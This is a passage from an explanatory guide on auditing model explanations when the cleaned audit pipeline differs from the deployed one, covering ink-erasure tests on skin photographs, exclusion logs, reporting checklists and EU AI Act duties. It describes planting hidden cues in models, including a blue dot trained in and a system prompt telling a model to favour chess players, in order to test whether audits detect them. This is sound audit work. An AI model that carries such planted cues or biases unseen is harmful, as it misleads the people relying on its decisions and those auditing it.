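The extra cases distort overall rates unless the auditor corrects for them. Suppose 5 per cent of the clinic's photographs carry ink, but half of those in the auditor's sample do. If removing the ink flips 30 per cent of decisions on marked photographs, it flips 15 per cent of decisions in the sample, but 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 per cent, of decisions in the clinic.

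The exclusion log should list every reason that applies to a file, not just the first. If a program rejects blurred photographs before it checks for ink, a photograph with both problems counts only as blurred, and the log undercounts the photographs with ink that the cleaning removed. Recording the model's output for each excluded file also helps, because it shows whether the exclusions remove one kind of decision more than another.

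Auditors can decide what to exclude before they look at any explanations. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, similarly recommends deciding which poor-quality images to exclude before building a model, not after measuring its performance, and documenting the problems in any that remain.

An audit also needs to log any files that the software handles differently from the rest. When Elabid and Arar trimmed silence from speech, their program left a recording untouched if less than half a second would have remained, and they counted these exceptions. At the 40-decibel setting, the rule affected at most 0.15 per cent of the files in any dataset. At 15 decibels, it affected 4.7 per cent of the genuine recordings in In-the-Wild and 1.8 per cent of the fakes. A larger share of the genuine recordings therefore went untrimmed, which could give a detector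 a faint new cue.

### Explaining the raw input first

It is safer to start with the raw file, processed exactly as in deployment. An auditor who sees the tidy explanations first may form a view of the model and then dismiss odd highlights in the raw ones as noise. The raw and tidy explanations should use the same method and settings and explain the same output. Any reference input should pass through the same pipeline as the case it is compared with.

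The two heatmaps may cover different areas at different magnifications, so the auditor needs to place both on the original file. The horse photograph described earlier was 500 pixels wide and 375 high before the pipeline shrank it and kept the central square of 224 by 224. Column u of the heatmap then corresponds to this column of the original:

62.5 + (375 / 224) × u

The heatmap covers columns 62.5 to 437.5. The auditor should shade the strips on either side as "not received" instead of scoring them zero. A zero would imply that the model received those pixels and the method gave them no credit. Each heatmap pixel covers about 2.8 original pixels, so the auditor divides its score among them to keep the total unchanged.

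The same applies to audio. If trimming removed the first 0.7 seconds of a recording, a highlight at 1.0 seconds in the trimmed version belongs at 1.7 seconds in the original.

### A test on 40 marked photographs

To test a suspected cue, the auditor edits the raw file and lets both pipelines process the result, because editing the model's input directly would skip the steps being audited. Removing the cue shows whether it matters in the cases that have it. Adding the cue to other cases can reveal effects that removal misses, and helps when there are few real examples.

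Suppose the auditor draws 40 marked photographs at random from the clinic's records and erases the ink from a copy of each. The auditor then runs both versions through both pipelines, with these results:

| Pipeline | Decisions that flip | Share | 95% interval | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed (whole photograph) | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% | 0.4 |
| Audit (tight crop) | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% | 0 |

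The auditor may conclude that erasing the ink changes the deployed system's decision on between about a fifth and just under half of the clinic's marked photographs. The audit pipeline hides most or all of this effect. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the pipelines, because 12 photographs flip only in the deployed pipeline and none flips only in the audit pipeline. If each such flip were equally likely to occur in either pipeline, the probability of all 12 occurring in the same one would be 2 × 0.5¹², or about 1 in 2,000.

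The true flip rate in the audit pipeline could be well above zero even though there were no flips in 40 random photographs. If the rate were r, the probability of seeing no flips would be (1 − r)⁴⁰. For a rate of 5 per cent, that probability is 13 per cent, so the result would not be unusual. It falls to 2.5 per cent when r is about 9 per cent, which is the upper limit of the interval. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 370 photographs without a flip.

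If cropping makes the marked and erased versions of a photograph identical, no model could give them different decisions. The auditor should check how many of the 40 pairs are identical after cropping. If all of them are, the observed rate of zero is no evidence about the model, and the 9 per cent limit allows for other photographs in which the crop leaves enough ink to change a decision. If some pairs still differ, the zero is weak evidence that the remaining traces of ink don't affect decisions.

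The ink may also affect the other 28 photographs, even though their classifications did not flip when it was erased. The hypothetical classifier would give exactly these results if 12 of the 40 spots were benign and 28 malignant. Erasing the ink would lower every score by 0.4, but the malignant spots would still reach the alarm threshold. The table includes the change in score because counting flips alone would miss the effect on those 28.

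The interval also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 40 pictures came from ten patients, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

### Edited inputs that look unnatural

Erasing ink can leave a smooth or discoloured patch, and the model may respond to that patch instead of the missing ink. The auditor can check for this by erasing an equal area of plain skin in the same 40 photographs. If this flips one decision, the erasing itself explains little of the result. If it flips ten, the original 12 flips are poor evidence that the model relies on ink.

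Another check is to draw the ink back onto the erased copy. If the score doesn't return to roughly its original value, the erasing probably changed something besides the ink. The auditor can also erase the ink in two ways, such as copying nearby skin over it and filling the gap with an image generator. A result that holds for both methods is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them.

Auditors can avoid digital editing by photographing the same skin with and without ink, as researchers did when testing a commercial melanoma classifier. This is rarely possible with old records, but auditors can instead compare unedited photographs that happen to have ink with similar ones that don't. This comparison avoids the problems that editing can introduce, though the two groups may differ in ways other than ink.

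Sound and text need similar checks. Elabid and Arar found that adding zeros to the end of a recording can change how a model represents the speech before them. Deleting a sentence may leave a paragraph that makes no sense, so replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length is often better.

### Running the model on what the cleaning discarded

An audit needs different tests for the whole cases that cleaning discards, such as blurred photographs, and for the parts it removes from other cases, such as the margins of an X-ray.

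When the cleaning removes whole cases, the auditor runs the deployed model on the excluded files and compares its error rate on them with its error rate on the remaining files. Suppose the cleaning drops 100 of 1,000 photographs, and the model classifies 95 per cent of the kept photographs and 70 per cent of the dropped ones correctly. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 92.5 per cent, only slightly below 95, even though its error rate is six times as high on the dropped photographs. Those photographs may just be harder to classify, so the higher error rate is a reason to look for a cue but does not prove there is one.

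To test the parts that preprocessing discards, the auditor can give the model only those parts, such as the margin of an image or the silence in a recording. As with the chest X-rays without lungs, a score well above chance shows that the model can use information in the discarded part, but a score near chance may only mean that the input was unusual for the model. Training a new model on the discarded part would not show whether the deployed model uses it.

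### Planting a known cue

An audit that finds no shortcut is reassuring only if it could have found one. To check this, an engineer trains a copy of the model further on data in which, for example, a small blue dot appears with most malignant spots. The engineer then confirms that the copy relies on the dot by adding it to pictures without one and counting how many decisions change. Next, a colleague who doesn't know about the dot runs the full audit, including the usual cleaning. If the cleaning crops out the dot, the audit will miss the shortcut, and the team will know that its procedure can hide shortcuts.

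The test also needs a second copy of the model, put through the same training without the dot. An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with planted hospital tags shows why. The table gives the similarity between heatmaps of tagged images and an ideal map of the tag (1 means identical), as a range across their four attribution methods.

| Images | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored it |
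|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods appeared to find the tag almost as well in a model that ignored it as in the model with the planted cue. With plain gradients, the simplest of the four methods, the match was slightly better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who tested only the model with the planted cue would have concluded that the methods worked. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the similarity index has problems, but a method that can't separate these two models still shouldn't reassure an auditor. TCAV, the concept-based method, gave fewer false alarms.

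A bold blue dot is also easier to find than most real shortcuts, so the engineer should plant several cues, including weak ones and ones that affect the whole picture, such as a slight change in contrast. Even then, a few successes are weak evidence that the audit works well. If it finds five out of five planted cues, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate on similar cues still extends down to about 48 per cent.

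Auditors who can use a model only through its API may be unable to retrain it. They could instead use the system prompt to instruct the model to favour, say, applicants who play chess, and check whether the audit detects the preference. This is a weaker test, because a model may follow a written instruction differently from a habit it learned in training.

### Cues nobody suspects

Ranking cases by how far their scores move between pipelines can reveal an unsuspected cue, but only if the cleaning removes it. Cropping, for example, wouldn't remove slightly higher contrast in sick patients' X-rays. A cue like this affects both scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

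An auditor can also search for these by grouping similar heatmaps, or by looking for cases where the model and a copy pruned on clean data disagree. Showing a random set of raw files to the people who produce them can help too. A nurse may know facts that would not appear in the data, such as that the clinic marks suspicious spots in violet ink or that the emergency department uses an older scanner.

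None of these methods guarantees that an audit will find every cue, but the blind test with planted cues gives the auditor a rough idea of how often the search misses one.

### Private data and missing logs

Privacy rules can require auditors to remove the cues they are looking for. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* advises researchers to check images for embedded text, dates and details of the institution, and to remove identifying information before sharing the data. These details include hospital tags, which are a well-known shortcut.

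The hospital can test the effect of anonymising the images before any data leave the building. Its staff run the original and anonymised images through the deployed model and share only the changes in score. If 3 of 500 decisions change, outside auditors can probably work with the anonymised images, but if 60 change, the audit should take place inside the hospital.

When outsiders need the images, staff could replace each real tag with an invented one of the same size, position and lettering. Using one consistent invented name per hospital preserves the link between the tag and the hospital. But the model learned from the real tags and may respond differently to the replacements, so staff should check that its scores stay about the same.

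Many systems discard the model's input after making a prediction. The auditor can recreate it if the raw file and the right version of the software are still available. Storing a hash (a short code computed from the input) with each prediction would let the auditor confirm that the recreated input is identical. If the raw files are gone, the auditor has to start recording inputs now, and the results will describe only the current pipeline.

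Even good records cover only some steps of a pipeline, and Leest and colleagues note that engineers can observe a change only in the steps they have set up to record it. If a join fails, the unmatched customers look inactive unless the system records which ones they are.

### Keeping the number of combinations down

Seven on/off preprocessing steps make 128 possible pipelines, but the auditor needs only two to start, the deployed one and the audit one. If the cue's effect clearly differs between them, the auditor can look for the step responsible by testing variants of each pipeline, where each variant switches a single step to its setting in the other pipeline. This takes 16 pipelines, including the original two.

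Auditors need to try both adding steps to the deployed pipeline and removing them from the audit pipeline, because steps can duplicate each other. Suppose a crop and a colour filter each remove the ink. Adding either one to the deployed pipeline eliminates the ink's effect, but taking only one out of the audit pipeline doesn't bring the effect back, because the other still removes the ink. An auditor who sees this mismatch has reason to test the two steps together. More complicated interactions could still go unnoticed.

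Testing 40 photographs, each with and without ink, takes 1,280 runs of the model for 16 pipelines and 10,240 for all 128. Adding pipelines doesn't add hand editing, because the auditor erases the ink from each raw photograph only once. Explanations are slower to compute than predictions, so it makes sense to run them only on the pipelines where the predictions differ.

### Cleaned inputs as a second condition

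Cleaned inputs are still useful alongside raw ones because they show what the model can do without the cue, which affects the choice of repair. If the skin classifier still finds melanomas in cropped photographs, the clinic may be able to prevent the false alarms by cropping every photograph first. If the classifier fails on the crops, as the chest X-ray networks did on images showing only the lungs, it probably needs retraining.

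Cleaning also removes unrelated variation, which makes small effects easier to measure. Suppose the change in score after an edit has a standard deviation of 0.2 on raw photographs and 0.1 on cleaned ones. The auditor then needs a quarter as many cleaned photographs to estimate the average change with the same precision. Cleaned benchmark data also usually come with reliable labels, whereas in real use the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

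The main risk is that readers will treat the cleaned result as a description of the deployed system. Reporting it beside the result from the deployed pipeline makes this less likely. Elabid and Arar recommend reporting both in studies of model layers on ASVspoof, after their four combinations of training and test data showed that trimming changed the ranking. For both pipelines, an audit report should give the number of cases, the exclusions by reason, the accuracy and the effect of each suspected cue. It should also give the results of the planted-cue test. If the auditors could not test the deployed pipeline, the report should state this next to the main result.

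### What medical reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines for medical AI already cover much of what the comparison and the exclusion log produce. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, present the current version of a widely used 44-item checklist. Researchers who follow it should:

- state their criteria for including and excluding cases, and for removing outliers;
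- describe the preprocessing in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including software versions and settings;
- state whether they selected some of the images or cropped parts of them, and whether a person or a program did it;
- describe how they removed identifying information;
- report how many patients, examinations or images they excluded under each criterion, with a flowchart;
- describe any explanation methods, their settings and how the study validated them.

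The item on cropping comes closest to addressing mismatched pipelines. Researchers should justify how any manual selection or cropping of images would fit the clinical problem. For example, a team that cropped out ink by hand would have to explain who would do so in a clinic. But no item specifically calls for results on the uncropped or excluded images. An item on robustness could cover such a test, but it refers only to "various assumptions or initial conditions".

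Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, list the minimum that studies of diagnostic accuracy should report. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist, developed with more than 240 people, covers exclusions of both participants and data, in the order researchers applied them. Readers can then tell whether a patient was ineligible or someone discarded an eligible patient's photograph because it had ink on it. Other items cover preprocessing, whether the mix of diseased and healthy cases matches the intended population, and whether the system's outputs are stored and available for audit. An auditor who wants to repeat an explanation needs the inputs as well as the stored outputs.

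Researchers often leave these details out. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) examined 421 studies using the original 2020 checklist and found that the typical study reported 68 per cent of the items that applied to it. At least half of the studies lacked a flowchart of exclusions, a description of how they removed identifying information, or an adequate account of their explanation methods and how they validated them. After 2020, studies reported exclusion flowcharts somewhat more often and preprocessing somewhat less often.

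The guidance is also uneven. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, reviewed 16 documents specific to medical imaging and found preprocessing requirements in 12. None covered the whole path from development to monitoring after deployment. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* (2026) found that only three of the papers it reviewed required reporting of de-identification methods.

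These guidelines mainly concern disclosure. Even when a study describes its crop perfectly, readers may still be unable to tell whether the crop hid a shortcut. But an auditor can use the description to work out what to undo.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

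The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage training, validation and testing data suitably, including how they label and clean it. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system. The Commission's *Annex 4* page requires the technical documentation to describe, where relevant, how developers selected the training data and how they cleaned it, for instance by detecting outliers.

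Article 10 doesn't explicitly require comparing the cleaned data with the deployed model's input, though an auditor could reasonably argue that testing only cropped photographs doesn't reflect a clinic that sends whole ones. It is also unclear whether a few examples chosen for an explanation count as "testing data".

The logging duty may help with missing records, since it requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to a degree that suits their purpose (European Commission, *Article 12*). But a log can show when a system scored a photograph without storing the pixels it received. Hospitals and employers that want auditors to be able to recreate those inputs should therefore ask for that capability when they buy a system.
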